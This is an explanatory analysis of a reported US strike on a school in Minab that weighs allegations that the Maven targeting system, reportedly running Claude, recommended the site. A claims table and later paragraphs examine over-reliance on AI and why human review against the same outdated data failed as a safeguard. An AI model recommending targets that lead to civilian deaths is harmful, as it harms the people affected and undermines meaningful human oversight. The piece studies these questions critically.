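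According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the US strike was a war crime.

Palantir replied that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven also reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike.

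| Claim | Who supports it | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| A strike on 28 February hit the school and killed more than 100 children | UN mission and several news organisations | Established, though exact death tolls differ |
| The missiles were American | UN mission; officials cited by Bloomberg | Well supported, although President Trump at first blamed Iran |
| Old intelligence and images contributed | Officials cited in the press | Reported in some detail, but without a published document |
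| Maven recommended the school site | Bloomberg | Alleged |
| Over-reliance on AI contributed | Officials cited in the press | Alleged; Palantir denies that its software was at fault |
| A person made the final decision | Retired general David Petraeus | A stated belief, not a finding |

Several of these claims are compatible, although people use them against each other. Palantir could be right that its product did not malfunction, and the officials could also be right that people relied on it too much, because software can work as designed and still pass on an old record. Petraeus's belief is also compatible with over-reliance, which is what it would be if a person approved the strike because the system recommended it.

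The number of targets is weaker evidence of rushed review than it seems. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, which would leave a single reviewer no time to check them, but many people may have shared the work, and planners can approve targets long before a war begins. Even a careful early review can be out of date by the time of the strike, however, because a building's use may change.

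A reviewer who checked the recommendation against the same outdated database would also miss the error. The recommendation and the database would agree because they shared a source, just as the second voice on a fraudulent call agrees with the first. A useful check would need independent evidence, such as a recent image or the judgment of an analyst who knew the area. If the reports of staffing cuts are accurate, there may have been fewer people to provide that evidence.

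Some coverage went beyond the available evidence. Less than four weeks after the strike, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) used the views of a Ukrainian drone developer to link it to the dangers of semi-autonomous warfare. The developer's opinion about this type of weapon is informed, but it is not evidence of what happened at Minab.

The Pentagon could settle much of this. It began an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which also relays a CNN report that a related intelligence review was delayed. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported for Reuters in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, but the Pentagon had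 not released them by 26 November 2026. To judge whether human review was a real safeguard, outsiders would need to know what Maven displayed about the school, how old that information was, how long the person who approved the target spent on it, whether the warnings reached that person, and how often reviewers rejected other recommendations.
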